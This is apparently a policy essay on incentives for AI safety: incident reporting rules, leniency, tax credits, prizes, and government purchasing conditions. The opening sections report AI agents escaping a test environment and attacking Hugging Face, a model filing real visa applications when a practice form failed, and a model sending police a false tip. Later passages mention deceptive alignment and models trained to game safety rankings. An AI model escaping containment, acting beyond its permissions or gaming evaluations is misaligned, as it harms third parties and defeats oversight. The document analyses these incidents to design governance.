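After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Some companies disclosed breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe companies deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

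On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form did not load, it found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

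The White House's AI policy task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the next day by announcing that AI companies had to report and fix such incidents as a matter of national security. The announcement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

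Without a stated penalty, the formula gives a company no reason to report. But the government had cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, so a company could reasonably fear what officials might do if they found it had hidden something. Such a vague threat may frighten companies into reporting, but they cannot tell which incidents to report or what will happen if they do.

Within days, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) described more precisely what to report. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The guidance covers events in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and gets around the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It excludes events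 in which a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

The agencies separately define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They also advise companies to score the severity of incidents, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. Hoefer notes that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of the cause and stronger controls before the company restarts the agent. Companies can share what they learn with all three agencies.

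NIST could collect incident reports on AI, as NASA does in aviation, because NIST does not fine anyone. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, where all three leading bills in Congress would put the new AI regulator. A law that creates the regulator should bar it from using NIST's incident reports to punish the companies that file them voluntarily.

### Leniency for companies that report cyberattacks

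According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS newsletter, the task force advised federal agencies in November to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith.

Reports conflict on whom this would protect. The CSIS summary refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and Reuters to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. The view that it would protect affected companies is better supported, partly because Reuters lists reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item on the task force's agenda.

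The difference matters because a bank that reports that an agent broke into its systems admits, at most, to weak security, while the agent's developer would be admitting that it caused the attack. Protecting the bank would still help expose the developer, since the bank's report might be the first sign that the agent had escaped.

A presidential memo dated December 7 asks agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging voluntary reports and to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. Because agencies still have time to act, a company that reports today cannot yet count on any new protection.

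The memo also conflicts with October's announcement. Leniency programmes usually reward voluntary reports, but the task force told AI developers that reporting was mandatory. Officials might therefore give a developer no credit for a report it was required to make. Agencies could resolve this by giving the discount for any prompt and complete report, whether or not the law required it.

### What the Justice Department offers

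On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The nine-page memo creates no new legal duties (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Unplanned behaviour by an AI system is not by itself a crime. Prosecutors will ask whether people at the company deliberately took part in the misconduct or deliberately ignored it.

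According to the memo, a company can get credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Catching a problem early enough to fix and report it "can strongly support" the conclusion that the programme worked. Setting technical permissions for an AI system and telling it to follow the law are not enough by themselves. The company should be able to explain what its AI is authorized to do, how it tracks risks and how managers learn about incidents. The memo also draws on the September White House accord.

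This approach partly avoids the problem Arlen described, because a company that deliberately doesn't look for violations may be treated more harshly than one that looks and reports what it finds. But the memo does not say how large the credit will be.

A broader policy, announced in March 2026, covers all corporate crimes except antitrust violations. Under it, a company that reports early may avoid criminal charges. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a company that falls just short of the conditions can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the recommended range of fines.

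If the low end of the fine range is $100 million, a company that reports but falls short of full leniency would pay $25 million to $50 million. Staying silent, with a 20 percent chance of detection, has an expected cost of $20 million. A company that expects to fall short would do better to hide the crime, unless a prosecution would cost it much more than the fine. With an even chance of full leniency, a company that reports would expect to pay between $12.5 million and $25 million, which could be less or more than the expected cost of silence. The law firm Steptoe points out that the department can decide whether to grant these benefits, so a cautious company will discount them.

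Criminal leniency also has little value if prosecutors cannot prove a crime, as may well happen when an AI agent hacks someone without instructions. A developer that reports such an incident gains protection from a charge it was unlikely to face and still exposes itself to lawsuits.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

State and European laws set firmer reporting duties than the federal government does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the European deadlines below come from the EU's code of practice.

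| Rule | Deadline | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | critical safety incidents |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | serious incidents |
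| Federal announcement of October 2026 | immediately | incidents involving the company's models |

New York gives companies three days to report an incident, while California gives them fifteen. Three days is enough time to warn other companies about an escaped AI agent that is still active, but not to establish why it escaped. The best arrangement is a short first notice followed by a full report, with no penalty for honest mistakes in the first notice.

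Reporting deadlines don't help if the law doesn't cover the incident. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI research organisation GovAI. The visa applications probably would have too, since they injured nobody.

OpenAI notified the EU about the attack on Hugging Face. But GovAI points out that European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with their competitors. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify what data developers must keep.

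A deadline that starts at discovery also favours companies that are slow to notice incidents. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline would have started only in late September, so Anthropic could have met it even though the police had an uncorrected false tip for about two months. Regulators could require companies to check their agents' outside activity at set intervals, such as every week, and treat a missed check as a violation.

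The fines for not reporting are too small to overcome the fear of lawsuits. In California the expected penalty is only $200,000, so a developer would save money by staying silent if reporting added more than that in civil claims. Companies have reported anyway, perhaps because they feared the scandal if someone else revealed the incident first. That fear is weakest for incidents that only the company knows about.

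### Claims that federal leniency leaves untouched

A company that reports to federal officials remains exposed to almost everyone else.

| Claim or penalty | Who brings it | Does federal leniency remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges under federal law | Justice Department | possibly, if prosecutors agree |
| Federal civil penalties | agencies such as the FTC | not yet, because agencies are still working on proposals |
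| Fines under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | California or New York | no |
| Consumer protection suits | state attorneys general | no |
| Negligence and product liability suits | victims | no |
| Claims that the company misled investors | shareholders | no |
| Fines under the AI Act | European Commission | no |

Hoefer explains that a candid incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, which a victim's lawyer also wants to prove. A company with good lawyers will therefore write as little as the rules allow. GovAI suggests testing safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports.

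Legislators can keep a company's incident report out of court and still let victims prove what happened with other evidence. American law bars victims' lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an aircraft accident as evidence in suits for damages, but the lawyers can still question witnesses and obtain the airline's records. A similar rule for AI would exclude a developer's own analysis but let victims use its logs and test results.

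Cartel victims can normally collect three times their losses, but Congress also reduced these damages in 2004 for companies that qualify for leniency and help the victims with their case. Such a company pays only for the losses it caused. If the $15 million of extra claims in the first example were triple damages, they would fall to $5 million, and the company would report if the fine were below $15 million instead of $5 million. The equivalent for AI incidents would be to waive punitive damages for companies that report promptly, while victims keep their right to full compensation.

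This conflicts with Weil's proposal to make companies pay punitive damages for small harms that could have been disasters. In the earlier example, those damages came to $800 million for each near miss. A company that hid such an incident and had a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to pay $160 million, while one that reported it could face the full $800 million. A law that combined the two ideas would have to reserve the large award for companies that hid the incident or caused it recklessly. That would take an act of Congress or separate laws in each state, because most of these claims arise under state law and federal agencies cannot change it by memo.

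## Paying for safety work and giving public recognition

Leniency reduces what a company loses when something goes wrong. A government can also pay for safety work directly or publicly recognise the companies that do it well.

| Reward | What earns it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | spending on qualifying work | the tax authority |
| Grant | a promising proposal | expert reviewers at an agency |
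| Prize | a result that meets published conditions | a panel or a test |
| Purchase guarantee | a product that meets the buyer's specification | the buying agency |
| Customer rebate | a sale of a certified product | a certifying body |
| Award | good practice or an outstanding result | examiners |

Tax credits and grants pay for effort, so the public bears the cost if the work fails. The other four mostly pay for results, which leaves that risk with the company.

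### Arbel's programme

"Catalytic regulation" is Arbel's name for rewards that make AI companies compete on safety. The April 2026 essay proposes four main ones:

- a tax credit for safety research
- an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for customers who subscribe to certified AI services, worth perhaps 10 percent of what they spend
- an "AI Safety Charter", which would give leading companies priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research
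- a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal for about three organisations a year

Arbel argues that rewards are easier to support politically, since a senator can back a tax credit without voting to restrict American companies in a race with China. Rewards could also produce the tests and methods that later rules would need. Arbel also points to workplace culture. Nuclear plants and aircraft carriers depend on staff who take care when nobody is watching, and rewards might strengthen the position of the people inside AI companies who already argue for caution.

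The political argument has weakened since April because Congress now has three bills that would let officials block dangerous models, though it has passed none of them. The argument that nobody yet knows what to require still holds. Arbel also doesn't rely on rewards alone. Another essay, listed on AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* page, supports giving the government the power to pause AI.

The tax proposal comes from a longer article, *Racing to Safety*, in which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI labs spend dozens or even hundreds of times as much on stronger models as on safety. A tax credit would make safety research more profitable without penalizing other research. As a penalty, the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, describes an additional tax on companies whose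 systems cause foreseeable harm.

The plan needs that additional tax. In the earlier example, a developer with the safety measure still had a 5 percent chance of a near miss each year. If it had to repay a $30 million credit after a near miss, the credit would be worth only $28.5 million on average, too little to change its decision. A developer that never bought the measure would have no credit to repay, but it would owe the additional tax after a near miss, and would owe it twice as often as a developer with the measure.

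### What a tax credit costs

The example developer loses $30 million a year by adopting a $40 million measure, so a tax credit would have to cover 75 percent of the cost to offset the loss. The best-known American proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), would cover 25 percent, or $10 million, leaving the developer $20 million short. The group promoted the idea for that year's budget bill (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025), but Congress left it out.

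The benefit could be smaller still. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the proposal with an invented company that also spends $40 million and receives a $10 million credit. But Haykel then treats the $10 million as tax-exempt income, which saves the company $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal corporate rate. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. Because companies that make a loss have no tax bill to cut, Haykel suggests letting them claim the credit in cash or transfer it to another company.

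A credit based on spending also leaves out lost sales. If the measure used computing power that could otherwise earn $20 million from customers, the gap would grow to $50 million, and the credit would have to equal 125 percent of the cost.

Windfall payments are a larger problem. Suppose the developer already spends $60 million a year on work that qualifies. If it adds the $40 million measure, a 75 percent credit applies to all $100 million, so the public pays $75 million, including $45 million for work the company was already doing. The measure's net benefit to society is only $10 million a year, so the policy does more harm than good if raising a dollar in tax costs the economy more than about 13 cents on top of the dollar itself.

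### Paying only for extra work

A government can avoid most of the windfall by crediting only spending above a baseline. With a baseline of $60 million, the developer has the same reason to buy the measure, but the credit costs $30 million instead of $75 million. Congress designed its 1981 research credit this way to encourage companies to start or expand research (Tax Notes, *Revisiting the Research Credit for Startups*).

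The choice of baseline matters because the measure costs $40 million every year. The table shows what a 75 percent credit pays a developer that adopts the measure and keeps it.

| Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Fixed at $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Average of the previous three years | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million | nothing |
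| Previous year | $30 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A baseline that follows recent spending penalizes a company for keeping up its effort. The developer would do better to run the measure every other year, because the baseline would fall in between and the developer could then collect another $30 million. The 1981 credit based its baseline on a three-year average, which Congress replaced in 1989 with a baseline tied to each company's past ratio of research to sales.

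A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. If the developer would have doubled its safety spending to $120 million anyway as it grew, the credit would pay it $45 million a year without producing any extra safety work. The developer could also postpone $20 million of work in the baseline year and collect an extra $15 million every year afterwards. A better rule for AI would set the baseline as a share of revenue or computing power, using a year that had already ended when legislators proposed the credit.

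Americans for Responsible Innovation would give a credit only to companies that spend more than they did the year before. But in Haykel's example, a company that meets this requirement gets credit for all its spending, not just the increase. With a 75 percent credit, the developer in the example could raise its spending from $60 million to $60.1 million and collect about $45 million.

### Telling safety research from other research

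Much AI research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training chatbots with human feedback, for example, made them refuse some harmful requests and also made them pleasant enough to sell. The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal covers eight areas, including data privacy and collaboration between humans and AI, so most of a company's product teams probably do some work that would qualify.

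Even if Arbel is right that companies wouldn't bother to divert a modest safety subsidy into stronger models, they could relabel existing work as safety work, which is easier and can pay well. If the example developer did this with $40 million of its ordinary research, a 75 percent credit would pay it $30 million, while buying the safety measure would only let it break even. A credit large enough to persuade the company to buy the measure therefore makes relabelling more profitable still.

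The remedy is a penalty large enough to deter false claims. If auditors catch one false claim in five, a developer that gains $30 million by cheating must expect to lose more than $150 million if caught. The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax. At that rate, the developer would repay the $30 million plus $22.5 million, so its expected loss would be $10.5 million, about a third of what it gained.

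Some companies relabel other spending as research to qualify for tax cuts. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24 percent of the research spending that firms reported.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's earlier draft, as Narotzki describes it, would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later. Waiting for perfect measures would leave safety research at a disadvantage. Broad categories are reasonable for a 25 percent credit, because a mistake costs relatively little. A 75 percent credit should cover only work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, or safety tools that the company gives away. Requiring companies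 to publish their findings, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would let outside researchers judge the work the public had paid for.

### What happened with orphan drugs

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. American regulators approved 10 such drugs in the decade before the act and 274 from 2006 to 2015, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). Half of the approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind.

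The Orphan Drug Act's tax credit can't explain all of this research. The act also gives each drug seven years of protection from competition. Over the same period, drug prices rose, and advances in genetics made it easier to design treatments for small groups of patients. The comparison shows that a large package of rewards can coincide with a great deal of useful research, which is weaker support than Arbel needs.

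Companies also learned to qualify by targeting a small group of patients within a common disease. The original law covered only drugs that could not be expected to earn back their costs from American sales. A year later Congress also covered drugs for conditions with fewer than 200,000 American patients, a test officials could apply without forecasting profits. From 2009 to 2015, 16 percent of orphan approvals were for groups defined by a biological marker, such as a gene mutation. Some of these drugs reflect real scientific progress, but Bagley and colleagues doubt that companies needed the reward to develop them all. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* describes one drug with 11 approved orphan uses.

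Companies claimed $2.3 billion in orphan drug tax credits in 2017, the year Congress cut the rate from 50 to 25 percent. Just under half of the drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2017 and 2021 were orphan drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* (2024).

An AI tax credit would be harder to police than the one for orphan drugs. FDA specialists decide whether a drug qualifies. *Orphan Drugs* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that even these specialists did not always record the information they needed. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan, the Treasury and the tax service would judge whether AI research qualifies, and could ask other agencies for advice.

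Governments can later recover some windfalls. Japan taxes companies whose orphan drugs earn more than 100 million yen a year until they have repaid their subsidies, according to RAPS's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Call for Orphan Drug Reform*. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes taking back American credits when a drug earns enough to suggest that the company would have developed it without them. Recovering subsidies for AI safety work would be difficult, because a testing programme has no sales of its own from which a government could judge whether the company needed the money.

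### Grants, vouchers and prizes

Grants help researchers who cannot pay for the work upfront. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared companies that narrowly won US Energy Department grants with companies that narrowly missed them. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while larger follow-on grants had little effect. Frontier developers already have investors, so grants for AI safety would probably achieve more at universities and small research groups.

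A priority review voucher rewards a company for a finished product without spending government money. Since 2007 the FDA has given vouchers to companies that win approval for drugs against certain neglected tropical diseases, and Congress later added rare childhood diseases. The holder can have another drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten, or sell the voucher. One sold for $350 million in 2015, and many later ones for around $100 million.

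The vouchers also produced windfalls. Novartis earned one in 2009 for a malaria drug that patients abroad had used for years, and Congress did not require new clinical studies for tropical disease vouchers until 2017. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2019) found that vouchers for childhood diseases did not increase the rate at which new drugs entered clinical trials, though more drugs moved from the first stage of trials to the second. A faster safety review would be a poor reward for an AI developer because the next model might need more scrutiny. Early access to government computing power would be a safer reward.

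Only the winner of a prize is paid, so prizes have to be large. If a $40 million project has a one-in-five chance of winning, the prize must exceed $200 million to be worth a company's attempt. Five companies might spend $200 million between them on the same problem. The sponsor also has to define success in advance. For AI, the sponsor could train models with hidden faults and pay the first team whose method reliably finds them, on condition that the team shares the method.

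The best historical evidence that prizes can work comes from *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), a study by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas of a century of British contests for farm machinery. Prizes attracted more competitors and improved the quality of patents, and medals had more effect than money.

A purchase guarantee works like a prize that grows with the number of units sold. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The first vaccines were already far along in development, so the promise probably expanded supply more than it encouraged invention. A government could similarly promise to buy licences for a safety tool and give them to every developer.

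Arbel would also let companies patent safety methods if they license them to everyone at a modest price. Four rivals each paying $7.5 million a year would cover a $30 million shortfall at no cost to taxpayers. But American courts often reject patents on abstract methods carried out by software, so many safety techniques might not qualify.

### Paying the customers

Arbel's usage credit would pay customers to choose certified AI services. It is attractive because it could influence foreign developers, just as American incentives for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products.

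It would also be expensive. The example developer has revenue of $1 billion, so a 10 percent credit for its customers could cost $100 million a year. The developer would adopt the measure if it gained at least $30 million of that through higher prices or extra sales. The same credit for Anthropic's customers could cost up to $6.8 billion a year at the company's third-quarter rate of revenue, and much of it would go to customers who would have subscribed anyway. In a 2017 study of American appliance rebates, Sébastien Houde and Joseph Aldy found that about 70 percent of claimants would have bought an efficient appliance without the rebate, and another 15 to 20 percent had only delayed their purchase by a few weeks.

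Certification is the other difficulty. Arbel wants certificates to cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested, but nobody can yet certify this resistance reliably. Arbel would start with basic requirements and update them once or twice a year. Even simple certificates need checking. In 2010, investigators for Congress obtained the government's Energy Star label for an imaginary petrol-powered alarm clock.

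### Safety flags

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Workplaces that qualify can fly a special flag and no longer face routine inspections. Arbel cites their injury rates, about 50 percent below the industry average, as evidence that recognition works.

But a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to join the programme, as GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) explains. Suppose half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries per 100 workers each year and the other half have six, for an average of four. If only the safer half joins, members have an injury rate 50 percent below average even if the programme has prevented no injuries. OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. It paid for a survey of members, but only 34 percent completed it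 and nobody checked their answers.

The reported rates were also unreliable. GAO found discrepancies at 35 percent of the sampled sites with available data, and some employees said managers used the programme's targets to pressure workers not to report injuries. Thirty member sites had fatal accidents between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA let 17 of them stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one that had three fatal accidents.

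Problems continued after that audit. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 13 percent of members had above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations, and most of them remained in the programme. Under OSHA's policy, a site with high injury rates could stay for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure and that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems.

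Exempting a programme's members from inspection may do harm, since California's random inspections reduced injuries. Arbel's charter carries a similar risk if "streamlined regulatory compliance" means less checking. An AI programme should keep inspecting its members and promptly remove those that fall below the standard.

### The Baldrige award and an AI medal

Arbel's other example is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to encourage better management. Winners receive no money. Arbel cites an estimate that the programme's benefits were about 820 times its costs, and NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* repeats the figure.

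The estimate comes from *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (Link and Scott, 2011). Link and Scott invited 273 organisations that had applied for the award to complete a survey, and 45 responded. Respondents estimated what they would have spent to do as well without the programme's management criteria, and how much customer satisfaction and efficiency they would have lost. Link and Scott then extended the results to all 273 organisations.

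| Benefits counted | Ratio for the 45 that responded | Ratio for all 273 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved by not developing their own criteria | 1.3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Plus gains to customers | 46 to 1 | 107 to 1 |
| Plus the extra value of sales above costs | 351 to 1 | 820 to 1 |

Satisfied applicants were probably more likely to answer, and nobody can check answers about a hypothetical situation. Most of the 820 comes from the last category, and some of those sales may have been taken from competitors. The number is far too uncertain to guide policy, though the programme may well be worth its cost.

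The survey also measured the value of the criteria, which organisations can use without winning the award, so it provides little evidence about prestige. A published guide to good safety practice, with feedback from trained examiners, might be more useful to copy than the award itself. The government has since handed most of the award's operations to two private organisations as part of its spending cuts, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Transition of Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*.

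Arbel argues that companies can game a tax credit but cannot fake the achievement behind a respected prize. Whether that is true depends on the judging, since a company can train its model to do well on the tests behind a public safety ranking, and a White House medal could go to the president's allies. Three medals a year would also be too many if only five frontier developers competed for them.

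Independent researchers should choose the winner, and they should be free to give no medal in a poor year or withdraw one if the company lied about its work. The medal would have to bring the example developer $30 million a year in extra profit to pay for the safety measure, which seems unlikely. The medal is more likely to influence researchers, who already compete for recognition and can choose which problem to work on next.

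## Using government purchasing to set safety conditions

A government that buys AI can refuse to buy from developers that don't meet its safety conditions. This puts more pressure on developers than offering a medal, because a company that ignores a medal loses only some prestige. Setting these conditions needs little new money if agencies were going to buy the product anyway, though a safer product may cost more.

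### The steps of a purchase

| Step | What the agency does | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | accepts bids only from companies that meet a condition, such as running a certain test | it cannot compete |
| Scoring | gives safer bids more points | it may lose to a safer rival, but can still win on price |
| Contract | writes the company's safety promises into a clause | breaking a promise becomes a breach of contract |
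| Performance | tests the product and requires notice of changes | the agency discovers the breach |
| Loss of work | ends the contract or, after serious misconduct, bars the company from new ones | it loses one contract or all its federal work |

A safety condition set early in the purchasing process does little unless the agency follows it through the later steps. If a company can win a contract by promising to monitor its model, and nobody checks whether it does, it can break the promise without penalty. Agencies also need several qualified sellers, because officials will be tempted to waive the condition if only one product meets their needs.

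### The profit at stake

A company's incentive to meet a purchasing condition equals the profit it would lose with the contract, which is much less than the contract's price. Suppose the example developer sells federal agencies $50 million of services a year, which cost $35 million to provide. If it lost this work, it would lose the revenue but also stop paying those costs. Meeting a condition that every agency enforced would therefore be worth $15 million a year to the developer, half of its $30 million gap.

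Weaker conditions put less money at stake. If extra points for safety, like the priority in Arbel's proposed charter, raised the developer's chance of winning the work from 40 to 60 percent, they would be worth 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million. The stake also shrinks if the developer can use the same computers to serve someone else. A developer with private customers waiting might replace $10 million of the lost profit, leaving $5 million at stake.

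Some federal sales of AI have brought in almost no money. Under agreements with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for many agencies, Anthropic charged $1 per user and Google $0.47 per agency. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Anthropic's new agreement, announced on October 27, gives agencies 40 percent off its usage prices and requires no minimum purchase. A company that sells at these prices presumably wants future sales or influence. An agency that threatens to cancel puts those prospects at risk, but very little current profit.

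### One product or two

Purchasing has a larger effect if the company makes the same change for its private customers. This is likely when the change is part of the basic design, costs little per customer and would be expensive to leave out of some copies. It also helps if private buyers want the change. If safety brought the example developer another $50 million in private sales, an increase of about 5 percent, the same 30 percent profit margin would produce the missing $15 million.

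A company is more likely to build a separate government version when the condition concerns settings, monitoring or where the computers are. If the developer could apply the safety measure to its government service alone for $8 million a year, it would keep $15 million of federal profit, for a net gain of $7 million. Its private customers, who account for 95 percent of its revenue, would use a model without the measure, so most of the risk to the public would remain.

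Separate government versions of AI models already exist, but they will not always be stricter than the public versions, because agencies often have good reasons to want fewer refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security agencies. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access.

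To avoid the split, an agency could require a company to run the same safety tests on every frontier model it releases. Using a purchase this way would come close to regulating the whole company, so it would be safer to base the requirement on a law passed by Congress.

### Airbags and computers

In the mid-1980s, the US General Services Administration ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side airbags. General Motors had sold roughly 10,000 cars with airbags a decade earlier, then dropped the option for lack of demand. The federal order gave Ford a guaranteed buyer and a fleet to show how airbags worked in ordinary driving, and Ford soon offered the airbag to other customers.

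The government's order for cars with airbags amounted to about one in every 2,200 cars sold in America in a year, so its profit alone could not have changed the industry. Carmakers also had a reason to learn about airbags even if they sold nothing to the government, because the Department of Transportation had announced in 1984 that new cars would need airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with some 1987 models. The purchase probably made airbags easier to adopt, but they became standard in every new car because Congress required them in a 1991 law, which took full effect for cars in the 1998 model year.

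Energy-efficient computers spread with less compulsion. The Environmental Protection Agency launched the Energy Star label in 1992 for computers that switched to a low-power mode when idle. In April 1993, President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies, together the world's largest computer buyer, to buy machines that met the standard. The agency estimated that roughly 80 percent of new computers and 95 percent of new monitors qualified by the end of the decade.

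The technology already existed in laptops and added little to the cost of a desktop computer, so manufacturers had no reason to make an inefficient version for other buyers. But many owners switched the low-power mode off, so sales of qualifying machines overstated the electricity saved. The label was new when the order came, and nobody knows how far it would have spread without the order.

The example developer's measure is less promising than either product, because it is expensive and mostly protects people other than the buyer. Government purchasing is better suited to cheap features that private buyers would also value, such as reliable logs of what an AI agent has done.

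### Cybersecurity for defence contractors

The defence department's experience with cybersecurity shows the risk of relying on contractors' promises. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive information had to follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements, and they generally reported their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections.

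The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began to include in contracts in November 2025.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic protections | the company, every year |
| 2 | the 110 requirements | usually an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | the 110 requirements and 24 more | government assessors |

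Certification has therefore replaced self-attestation only for more sensitive work. Under the department's schedule, outside certification at Level 2 became a general condition of new contracts in November 2026, about seven years after officials announced the programme. An AI programme would be needed sooner, so it would have to start with a short list of conditions and add to it.

The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company just over $100,000 every three years, on top of the cost of the security itself. A supplier that earns $30,000 a year from defence work would do better to give that work up. If it did, the government could lose a useful product, and the supplier's security would be no better than before. Like any scheme that uses outside assessors, this one also has the problem of making sure its certificates are reliable.

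### The price of a false statement

A company that lies about safety to win a government contract could lose more than the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberately ignoring the truth or being reckless about it. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Many of the health care awards that Dyck and colleagues linked to employees exposing fraud were made under this law.

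The contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company the following year that its true score was −142, but it corrected the figure only after receiving a government subpoena. The government needed no evidence that hackers had stolen anything to pursue the case, which also covered other security failures. The company paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

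Suppose agencies require the example developer to adopt the safety measure and accept its word that it has done so. The table assumes that the company has a one-in-five chance of having to pay if it lies, and that a court treats the full $50 million price as the government's loss.

| Choice | Cost after the company's own saving | Federal profit | Expected payment for lying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
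| Adopt the measure | $30 million | $15 million | nothing | loses $15 million |
| Refuse and give up federal work | nothing | nothing | nothing | breaks even |
| Lie, without a False Claims Act | nothing | $15 million | nothing | gains $15 million |
| Lie, with the act | nothing | $15 million | $30 million | loses $15 million |

The act makes lying unprofitable, but the developer's best option is then to give up its federal work, so another instrument still has to supply the other $15 million. The act is also a weaker deterrent if the court decides the service was worth most of its price. If the loss were only $10 million, the expected payment would be $6 million, and lying would be worth $9 million.

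The False Claims Act works best with specific promises, because a statement that the company ran a named test on a certain date is much easier to disprove than a promise to make reasonable efforts. Officials also have to respond when they learn of a violation. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement must have been material to the government's decision to pay, so an agency that keeps paying after it learns of a violation gives the company strong evidence that the violation was not material.

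### American rules for buying AI

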